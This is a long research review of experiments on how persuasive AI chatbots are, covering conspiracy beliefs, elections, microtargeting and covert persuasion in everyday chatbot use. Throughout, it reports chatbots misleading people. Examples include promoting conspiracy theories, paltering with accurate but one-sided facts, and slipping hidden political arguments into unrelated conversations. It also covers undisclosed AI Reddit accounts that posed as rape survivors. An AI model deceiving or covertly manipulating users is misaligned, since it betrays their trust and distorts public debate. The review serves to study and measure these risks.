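In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot promotes a falsehood, as opposed to making mistakes while defending a reasonable policy. Each of the 2,724 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the assassination of President Kennedy, and then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it.

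The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safety training removed. This version raised belief by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. OpenAI's safeguards made no noticeable difference in the second experiment, where the ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points or lowered it by 12.9.

Participants also liked the chatbot better when it misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more than among people whose theory it had debunked. One likely reason is that they had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot validated their suspicions while the honest one contradicted them.

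In the third experiment, the team told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking a theory still lowered belief in it by 11.2 points, but promoting it now raised belief by only 4.8. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. Its effect was smaller even when it did promote the theory.

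That instruction protects people only from chatbots whose owners want them to be honest, because a propagandist would leave it out. Even with the instruction, a chatbot can mislead people with accurate statements that lack context, a practice known as paltering. A fact-checker who examined claims one at a time would have found little to object to in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, yet belief in the theory still rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment.

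Truth seems to have an advantage over falsehood in producing large changes of mind, despite the apparent balance between them. In the first experiment, 16% of people whose theory the chatbot debunked moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those whose theory it promoted. Participants began near the middle of the scale, so the results do not show that a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic. The team corrected the falsehoods at the end of each session, as research ethics required, so nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

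### Voters in three countries

People often have weaker opinions about a policy or an old conspiracy theory than about a candidate for president. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were held that day.

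The table compares people who talked with a candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the rival's.

| Election | Participants | Chatbot's candidate | Extra stated votes for that candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, 2024** | About 2,300 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| | | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| **Canada, 2025** | About 1,500 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| | | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
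| **Poland, 2025 (first round)** | About 2,100 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| | | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures overstate the effect of one chatbot alone, because the rival's chatbot was pushing the comparison group the other way. Comparing each person's answers before and after the conversation gives smaller numbers. The Carney chatbot raised his stated vote by 5.0 points, the Harris chatbot raised hers by 2.1, and the Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4.

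The team also measured preference between the American candidates on a 100-point scale. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. That is roughly four times the effect of advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", but substantially bigger than would be expected from video advertisements.

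American voters may have changed their opinions less because they already knew so much about the candidates, especially Trump. A fourth experiment fits this explanation. About 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, which few voters have settled views on, and their opinions moved by more than ten points. Differences between the samples or the years could also have contributed, so the comparison between countries is only suggestive.

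The team told some of the election chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the Poilievre chatbot's effect on the stated vote for him fell from 7.2 points to 2.5 under this restriction, which strongly supports the idea that information persuades. But the restriction made no significant difference to the vote for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (*Nature*, 2025), Vargiu and Nai noted that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the team had told every chatbot to stick to the facts. Telling the chatbots to be truthful evidently could not make up for errors or gaps in what the models had learned.

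### Against advertisements and human experts

The election study used advertising figures from earlier campaigns. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with advertising more directly. Some of their 12,988 participants watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be allowed to pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others discussed the policy with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. In the earlier experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, an older chatbot had been only as persuasive as a video.

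On a second issue, opposition to a higher minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. This comparison is less reliable because the video failed to load. The team instead took the video's effect from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

Even in the first comparison, the chatbots had more time to persuade people than the video did. They typically wrote about 614 words over seven turns, which takes several minutes to read and answer, while nobody watched the video for more than a minute. A campaign that wants the most persuasion per minute of attention might still prefer the video.

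In November 2025 the team ran a second experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It had no video condition, so the claim that these newer models beat advertising rests on an indirect comparison. Across both experiments, the Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the rise in persuasiveness to general gains in ability, but Grok's ranking counts against a simple link. They note in their introduction that Grok 4 got about twice the score of a leading OpenAI model on a difficult test of expert knowledge. Post-training, which was important in the *Science* study, is a better explanation. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

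Human experts provide a harder standard than a video. Hackenburg and colleagues paid several groups of people to argue about ten British policies over text chat:

| Persuader | Average change of opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary survey participants** | 4.7 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 |
| **Winners of an online persuasion tournament** | 7.2 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 |
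| **AI** | About 14 |

None of the 275 people in the first two studies was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI was on average. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier experiments and found an average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans of only 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Those experiments used older models, so the newer result is more relevant to current systems, but it applies to strangers typing to one another. Canvassers normally work face to face, and a friend or a family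 doctor has a relationship with the listener that no participant in that study had.

### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect fades within a month. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after that time, and in the American election experiment, about a third remained.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. One conversation with an AI can therefore still have a small effect on someone's opinion months later.

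A persuader could try to make up for this fading by talking to people repeatedly. Nobody has yet established whether further conversations would strengthen the effect, only restore what had faded, or start to annoy people.

### From paid participants to public debate

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education, the results hardly changed. But reweighting cannot represent people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot. The conversations were also more focused on persuasion than usual. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip arguments into people's everyday use of it for eight weeks, opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as after one openly persuasive conversation.

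Opinions in these studies are self-reported, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This is a real risk because participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Politeness towards researchers would not easily explain an effect that lasts ten months, but it may explain part of the larger effect measured a minute after the conversation. The later figures are therefore a safer guide to real changes of mind. There is also some evidence that behaviour changes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with an AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points.

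Each participant heard only one side, which is the most important difference from real politics. If both parties in an American election used chatbots, much of the effect would cancel out. Suppose each party's chatbot talked with 100,000 people and had the before-and-after effects that Lin and colleagues measured. Harris would gain about 2,130 votes and Trump about 1,410, a net advantage to Harris of only about 720 votes among 200,000 people.

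That calculation assumes that each voter talks with one chatbot. The closest evidence on people who hear both sides comes from Costello and colleagues. After GPT-4o had promoted a conspiracy theory in the first experiment, a second conversation refuting the false claims lowered belief by 17.7 points, leaving participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. This is encouraging, but the conditions favored the correction. The researchers had told participants that the first chatbot had misled them, and the correction was true and came last. In a campaign, each chatbot would accuse the other of lying, and many people would never hear the second one.

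For the two sides' persuasion to cancel out, they also need equally good models and equal access to voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best models, the companies that supply them would still decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. A company could tilt the debate without making false claims if its chatbot produced fluent arguments for one party's tax plan but refused requests to defend the other's.

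## Does tailoring the message to the individual make it stronger?

Much of the fear about AI persuasion concerns personal data and goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data from about 50 million people to target advertisements in the 2016 American election. The firm boasted it could win voters by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, consider those claims probably exaggerated. They and others have since tested whether language models can do what the firm claimed it could.

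### What targeting means

People use the word "targeting" for three activities. A group that opposes a new airport can choose its audience by writing only to people who live under the flight path. It can choose between finished messages, sending parents a leaflet about noise and shopkeepers one about traffic. Or it can rewrite its argument for one person, such as a retired nurse who sleeps badly. Campaigns have long done the first two, but rewriting for millions of individuals was too expensive before language models.

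In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues used machine learning to predict which prewritten message would work best on each kind of person. On one policy, targeted messages were about 70% more persuasive than untargeted ones, but the gain varied by policy and was smaller in a second experiment. According to MIT News, targeting by one attribute worked as well as targeting by several, so a campaign that knows little more than a voter's party may already get most of the benefit.

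A campaign can also look for a single message that works on nearly everyone. Tailored messages therefore have to beat a good general message, which is harder than beating no message. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) collects 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people.

### How a language model tailors an argument

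The simplest method is to add a short profile of the person to the model's instructions, such as their age, occupation and party, so that the model can adapt its arguments and tone. The model usually has no other information about the person, so it relies on what its training text associates, on average, with people of that description.

The profile can come from a survey, a voter database or the person's own posts. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which a computer judged people's personalities from 300 Facebook likes more accurately than their spouses did.

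Conversation provides more direct information than a profile. If a woman says she opposes a carbon tax because of her heating bill, the chatbot can talk about heating bills. Any competent chatbot will do this without a profile, so even the "generic" chatbots in conversation experiments tailor their arguments to some extent. An artificial companion could collect such details over months.

### The debate experiment and its correction

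The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from an experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). They recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent was also given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

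When GPT-4 had the data, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without data. Odds make the effect sound larger than it is. If 30% of people agreed with a human opponent after the debate, that increase would raise the share to about 44%. GPT-4 without the data would raise it to about 34%, but its difference from human debaters could be due to chance. Human debaters who received the data did no better than those who did not.

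The 81.2% figure includes any advantage GPT-4 has over an ordinary person, so it doesn't isolate the value of personal data. But *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and describes a "consensus" that personalisation is decisive.

The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The original article called that difference statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed. The data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an uncertainty range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, so the experiment is compatible with a large benefit from tailoring or none.

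### What larger experiments found

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested tailoring on 8,587 Americans. Most read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had just written on one of four issues. GPT-4 received no information about some readers, between one and nine correct details about others, such as religion or party, and incorrect details about a third group. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved support, compared with no message.

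| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to a wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digital privacy** | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| **Sanctions on China** | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| **Support for NATO** | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| **Renewable energy** | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted average** | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The generic message did better than the tailored one on China and NATO. Tailoring had a small lead on digital privacy, but that lead and the overall difference between the two messages could both be due to chance. Giving the model more details did not help either.

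A message about NATO written for the wrong sort of person had almost no effect, so GPT-4 was evidently using the profile, and whether it fit the reader mattered. But tailoring to the right person didn't beat a general argument. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments may concern the issue itself and have little to do with the reader. The model may also misjudge what a group believes, or reduce all Democrats, say, to one stereotype. An operator working from an outdated database would risk weakening its messages.

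Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on schools with 1,819. Generic and tailored messages from GPT-4 had about the same effect, and the experiments could have detected a difference of more than about 1.5 points. When the team reduced each message to a one-sentence summary, the two kinds made largely the same arguments, which suggests that tailoring changed the presentation more than the substance.

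The *Science* study was the largest, so its estimate is the most precise. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalisation: giving the model the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it, training models on conversations that included this information and nine personal details, and selecting replies with a reward model that used all of this information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (uncertainty range 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, a gain of about 5%. No method added more than one point. The two smaller studies could easily have missed such a small gain, so their results do not contradict this one.

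### Personality and moral values

Age and party may be the wrong things to tailor a message to. Simchon and colleagues instead used openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a taste for novelty. In four studies with between 440 and 804 British participants, people rated how persuasive they found ten political advertisements. They gave higher ratings to those whose style suited their level of openness.

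Matching advertisements to people's openness had a small effect. The match mattered more than twice as much for real Facebook advertisements as for versions that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit more or less open people. With the older GPT-3, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The team calculated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would lead about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 to rate an advertisement above the midpoint of the scale. The advantage seems fairly robust, since Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that it persisted when pop-ups warned people that they were being targeted.

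In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tailored whole conversations to people's moral values. They randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o or to have no conversation. They used a questionnaire to measure how much each person cared about suffering, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, then gave the chatbot the results and instructed it to argue in those terms. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure. A week later, most of the gain had faded, and what remained was no longer reliably distinguishable from zero.

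GPT-4o wasn't very good at following the profiles. It made fairness its main theme in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the person valued. It used both of a person's top two values in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards transgender people improved by about 4.8 points more when it used both values than when it used neither.

This is the most encouraging recent evidence for tailoring, but the comparison was not randomised. People who were already easier to persuade may also have been easier for the model to match, although the team adjusted for their politics, initial feelings and engagement. The experiment also had no group that had a generic conversation, so we can't separate the effect of matching values from the effect of talking to a persuasive chatbot.

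### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. Tailored AI looks strong when compared with no message or an ordinary human opponent, but much weaker when compared with the same AI without a profile of the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 people, that tested generic, personalised and falsely personalised charity appeals. Language models outperformed human writers across these levels of personalisation, so their advantage did not depend on knowing the reader.

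It also matters what a study measures. Simchon and colleagues measured how persuasive people thought an advertisement was, but acknowledge that such ratings correlate only moderately (0.41) with actual attitudes or intentions. People may like a message that suits them without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but had no consistent effect on whether they donated to charity.

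Researchers disagree most about the quality of the data. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological ones, and that GPT-4 had hardly personalised its messages. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts concede that GPT-4 did little to personalise the messages, but argue that party, race and age strongly shape political views and that campaigns can obtain these facts, unlike personality scores. The *Science* study further weakens the objection about demographic data, because its models had people's own explanations of their opinions and tailoring still made them only slightly more persuasive. Nobody has yet run a test of that size with detailed psychological profiles.

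Message length may also matter. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its arguments carefully, and a profile could help it choose. A chatbot with room for 25 factual claims has less need to choose. If this guess is right, tailoring should help most in short formats such as advertisements and replies on social media.

How much tailoring helps also depends on the issue. It adds nothing if nearly everyone finds the same argument for a policy convincing, but it helps more when an argument that attracts one group puts off another.

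### Profiling people on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested tailored messages outside the laboratory, without telling the people involved. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder.

The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. A generic model saw only the post. A personalised model also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had guessed from the author's earlier public posts, without a questionnaire. A third model was trained on comments that had previously changed people's minds on the forum.

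The experiment became a scandal when the researchers told the forum's moderators about it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that critics objected most to the lack of informed consent. Some accounts had also falsely claimed to be rape survivors, and one had posed as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The university stood by its approval of the study, but the lead researcher received a warning. The moderators rejected the defence that nobody had done such an experiment before and told users, "We think this was wrong." 404 Media reported that Reddit was making formal legal demands against the researchers, and that the university said the results would not be published.

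Studying persuasion where it happens is worthwhile, since paid volunteers know they are in an experiment. But the people on r/ChangeMyView had agreed to hear other users' arguments, not to let a program search their histories for ways to influence them, and the researchers didn't need to deceive them about a rape to test whether a profile makes a message more persuasive.

The draft results are weak evidence for tailoring. The personalised replies had the highest success rate, 18%, but Dataconomy (2025) reports that all three kinds of AI reply, including the generic one, outperformed human commenters. If the three groups were about equal in size, each contained roughly 600 comments, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about six percentage points. The invented life stories could also explain part of the AI's lead over humans. The forum attracts people who ask to have their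 own minds changed, so they are unusual among social media users.

### Finding people who are open to a message

Even if tailored wording adds little, personal data can still help a campaign decide whom to approach. In the *Science* study, people who initially disagreed moved about 60% more than participants as a whole, so finding them and getting them to talk would shift opinion far more than the 5% gained from personalisation. But bigger shifts in opinion don't always produce more votes, and a campaign that wants votes should look for people near the middle of the scale.

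*A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018) simulated an election and found that targeted campaigns could gain by concentrating on voters who already viewed the candidate favourably. That finding depends on the simulation's assumptions, and real campaigns have had mixed results. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social media advertisements against Donald Trump in 2020, aimed at two million voters whom the campaign considered persuadable. It found no evidence that the programme changed turnout on average. Turnout rose slightly among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and, if anything, fell among those who leaned towards Trump, so the choice of audience mattered.

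Language models could make this selection cheaper by guessing people's views from their posts, as the Zurich team's model did. Wrong guesses would also do less harm than in tailoring, where a message written for the wrong person can lose most of its force. Sending a good general message to the wrong person wastes only one contact.

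## How much persuasion remains when people use chatbots in ordinary life?

Most people use chatbots for things like writing an email or planning a trip, and nobody pays them to hear a political argument. In November 2026, Velez and colleagues published a field experiment designed to resemble everyday use. They built a chatbot service, gave voters a month to get used to it, and then secretly instructed it to argue with some of them whenever it had a chance.

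### A chatbot that argued in passing

The service worked much like ChatGPT or Claude. It could search the web and run on a phone, and users could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. Two capable models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the replies. The team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, even though the study paid participants.

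For four weeks, participants did small paid tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip or looking up economic data. The team then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. A control group of 1,106 used the ordinary version. The other 632 also used the ordinary version, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. The team paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week about whatever they liked.

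The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the discussion already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. For example, a man who asked how to retrain after losing his job might get useful advice, followed by a remark that a guaranteed income would give people time to retrain.

The team chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy subject for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it comes up naturally when people talk about money or work. It is also a policy an AI company might want to promote, as a response to the job losses its products cause.

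### What eight weeks achieved

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. The uncertainty range for the stealth effect is almost zero to 0.069. When the team treated support for basic income as a vote, stealth persuasion gained 1 percentage point and the open conversation gained 21. The 1-point gain could easily be due to chance, since its range runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The team also ran seven weekly surveys during the experiment and found no effect, nor any sign that one was building up.

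An effect of 0.034 is about as large as a campaign advertisement's effect on how favourably people see a candidate. That is small, but campaigns spend heavily on advertisements.

In the team's tests before the launch, both models persuaded paid survey participants. One open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

The team had expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to every participant's home screen. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never encountered basic income, and the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

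A rate of 3.4% left out a surprising number of people. The average participant had about 65 conversations, or roughly two mentions each. If those mentions had been spread at random, nearly nine in ten people would have seen at least one. But some people kept returning to money and work, while others never discussed them. A persuader who relies on natural openings will therefore reach the same people repeatedly and miss many others.

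Some of the mentions were not very persuasive either. When the chatbot was supposed to oppose basic income, it often described the benefits before expressing any doubts. Only 44% of the stealth group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued for the intended side.

### Why rarity alone does not explain the gap

The team could estimate how far the argument moved the people it reached. Among participants who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, then:

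average effect on the whole group = share reached × effect on those reached

0.034 = 0.51 × effect on those reached

effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The team's own figure is 0.068, with a range from zero to 0.136. If rarity explained the whole tenfold gap, the people reached would have moved by about 0.36, as they did after an open conversation, and the average for the whole group would have been about 0.18. Missing about half of the people therefore accounts for a factor of two, and the weakness of the message accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

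The message was weak partly because it was short. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences about basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. A passing remark is too short to include the many facts that seem to make chatbots persuasive, and it doesn't address the reader's objections.

Timing also made the message look weaker. The team measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the stealth group had last read an argument about basic income weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect on people reached was 0.14, twice as high. This is only suggestive, because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others.

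The effect of the open conversation would presumably have faded too, but nobody knows by how much, because the team cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later when the stealth effect turned out to be so small. If the open conversation's effect had faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* study, about 0.14 would have remained after a month. That is twice the 0.07 for people who met the stealth argument, rather than ten times.

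Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They used each person's conversations from the first month to predict how often basic income would come up. The third of the stealth group with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the lowest had 0.78, but the highest third was no more persuaded. This is good evidence that a passing remark persuades people much less than an open conversation does, but extra remarks could still have a small effect. At the average rate, one more persuasive conversation would add only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment could easily have missed.

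A pilot study on the same service gives more reason to worry. In July 2026 the team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to emphasise the mental health benefits, leave out the harms and steer web searches towards favourable sources. For the others, it gave a balanced account. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and almost zero after nine. But two months later, people who had talked to the biased version were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

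Hidden persuasion can therefore work reasonably well when the user is already discussing the subject. A company that wanted to influence opinion would probably have more success slanting its chatbot's answers to political questions than slipping politics into unrelated conversations.

### What users noticed

People in the stealth group rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, by similar amounts. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

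Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost because it could drive users away. The evidence for this is limited, because participants only said they were less willing to continue, and weekly payments gave them a reason to stay whatever they thought of the chatbot. Users outside the study can quickly switch to a competitor. The study also warned participants that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert to it or more forgiving of it.

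In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" even when users had not raised a relevant subject, but by 17 May Zeynep Tufekci had written a New York Times column about the episode.

A company that wants to persuade its users therefore faces a trade-off, because its chatbot must argue often or forcefully to change many minds, and people notice when it does. Independent audits could also detect a change in its answers. To test how users might react to a more forceful chatbot, the team generated openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that had received stealth replies. A program trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of cases.

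According to the team's classifier, the average participant had about 18 conversations that could have led to basic income, but the chatbot raised it in only 11% of them. When the chatbot forced the subject into the last paragraph of a reply, a second model often deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it. A company could have its chatbot use several times as many openings without behaving anything like Grok, though nobody has tested how many users would notice.

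### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined to include academic research and help with government services. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for.

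Other data also suggest that people rarely discuss politics with chatbots. On the service that Velez and colleagues built, 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations, 66th out of 189 topics and next to home furnishing. Only 3% of these ended in advice or a recommendation. People who raise politics are probably also among the hardest to persuade, since they tend to follow it closely and have firm opinions.

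These low figures come from ordinary weeks, and political use rises sharply around a vote. Free Systems found that the share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states with primary elections in May. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, the latter about ten times the September share. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity reached just over 1% in the weeks before the 2024 vote, but that figure covers all of Anthropic's products and a longer period, so the two years are only roughly comparable.

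Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But in judicial races and on ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. Few voters know anything about the candidates for a judgeship, so most have little reason to resist a recommendation. Inattention and firm opinions limit persuasion elsewhere, but both limits are weaker in these contests.

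The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Taylor, a liberal Democratic voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. She asked Claude for strategic advice, and it recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Because Taylor had asked for the advice, if a company had wanted to favour Bass, it could have done so in that answer without arousing suspicion.

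All these figures come from Claude or from a paid study. Grok and ChatGPT have different users, who may discuss politics more or less often.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

A political campaign does not own a popular chatbot, so it has to pay for people's attention. The cost model by Chen and colleagues (released in 2025, published in a journal in 2026) includes that expense. It calculates the cost per vote by dividing the cost of one contact by the chance that the contact gains a vote.

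For chatbots, the team assumed that the one-month effect of 5 percentage points would be just as large in real life, so every 20 conversations would gain one vote. They tried three ways of recruiting people. An advertisement on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. Another advertisement, which offered people a dollar, cost about $264, including the gift cards, and produced 102 conversations. The third method was Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

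| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed gain in support, in percentage points | Cost per vote | Votes within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot, unpaid Meta users** | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | Not estimated |
| **Chatbot, Meta users offered $1** | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000 |
| **Chatbot, Prolific** | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 |
| **YouTube advertisement** | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 |

The team estimates that it takes 2,000 views of the YouTube advertisement, at five cents each, to gain one vote, assuming the advertisement has only 1% of the effect measured in the survey.

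The chatbot's lower price in this table depends on several generous choices. To calculate the price per conversation, the team counted everyone who typed at least one message. Of the 102 people in the second Meta test, only 73 typed two or more. Counting only those 73 raises the price from $53 to about $73 per vote.

The price of the advertisement matters even more. Political consultants said they had paid five cents a view during the 2024 election season. Google's figures were between $2.70 and $8.10 per thousand views, which would bring the cost per vote down to between $5 and $16. At those prices, YouTube advertising costs less per vote than every version of the chatbot, even if 99% of the advertisement's effect disappears.

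The chatbot's effect would probably shrink outside a survey as well. Chen and colleagues' transcripts support this, since the people they recruited through Meta were less engaged or less open to persuasion than those on Prolific. The chatbot would lose its advantage over a $100 advertisement if its effect fell by a quarter to a half, depending on how people were recruited. The 90% gap in the basic income experiment does not apply here, because someone who clicks on an advertisement to discuss politics gets a full conversation rather than a passing remark.

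Newer models could lower the estimated cost per vote. The chatbots that Chen, Kalla and Le tested in August 2025 were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a video. If their lasting effect were also 1.5 times as large, the chatbot's cost per vote would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49.

The model's results are too uncertain to show which method is cheaper, but its estimate of the available audience is more useful. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so even a campaign that talked to all of them would gain only about 5,500 votes. To gain more, it would have to advertise to other people, most of whom ignore the invitation. Counting "votes" is also a simplification, because the experiment measured support for lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants, and people can change their minds about tuition without changing their vote.

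### How far the sceptics are right

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots are persuasive in experiments but calls this the "easy" part. A persuader must first win someone's attention and then shift a view the person already holds. He expects both obstacles to last for the foreseeable future and to limit good uses too, such as helping people stop smoking.

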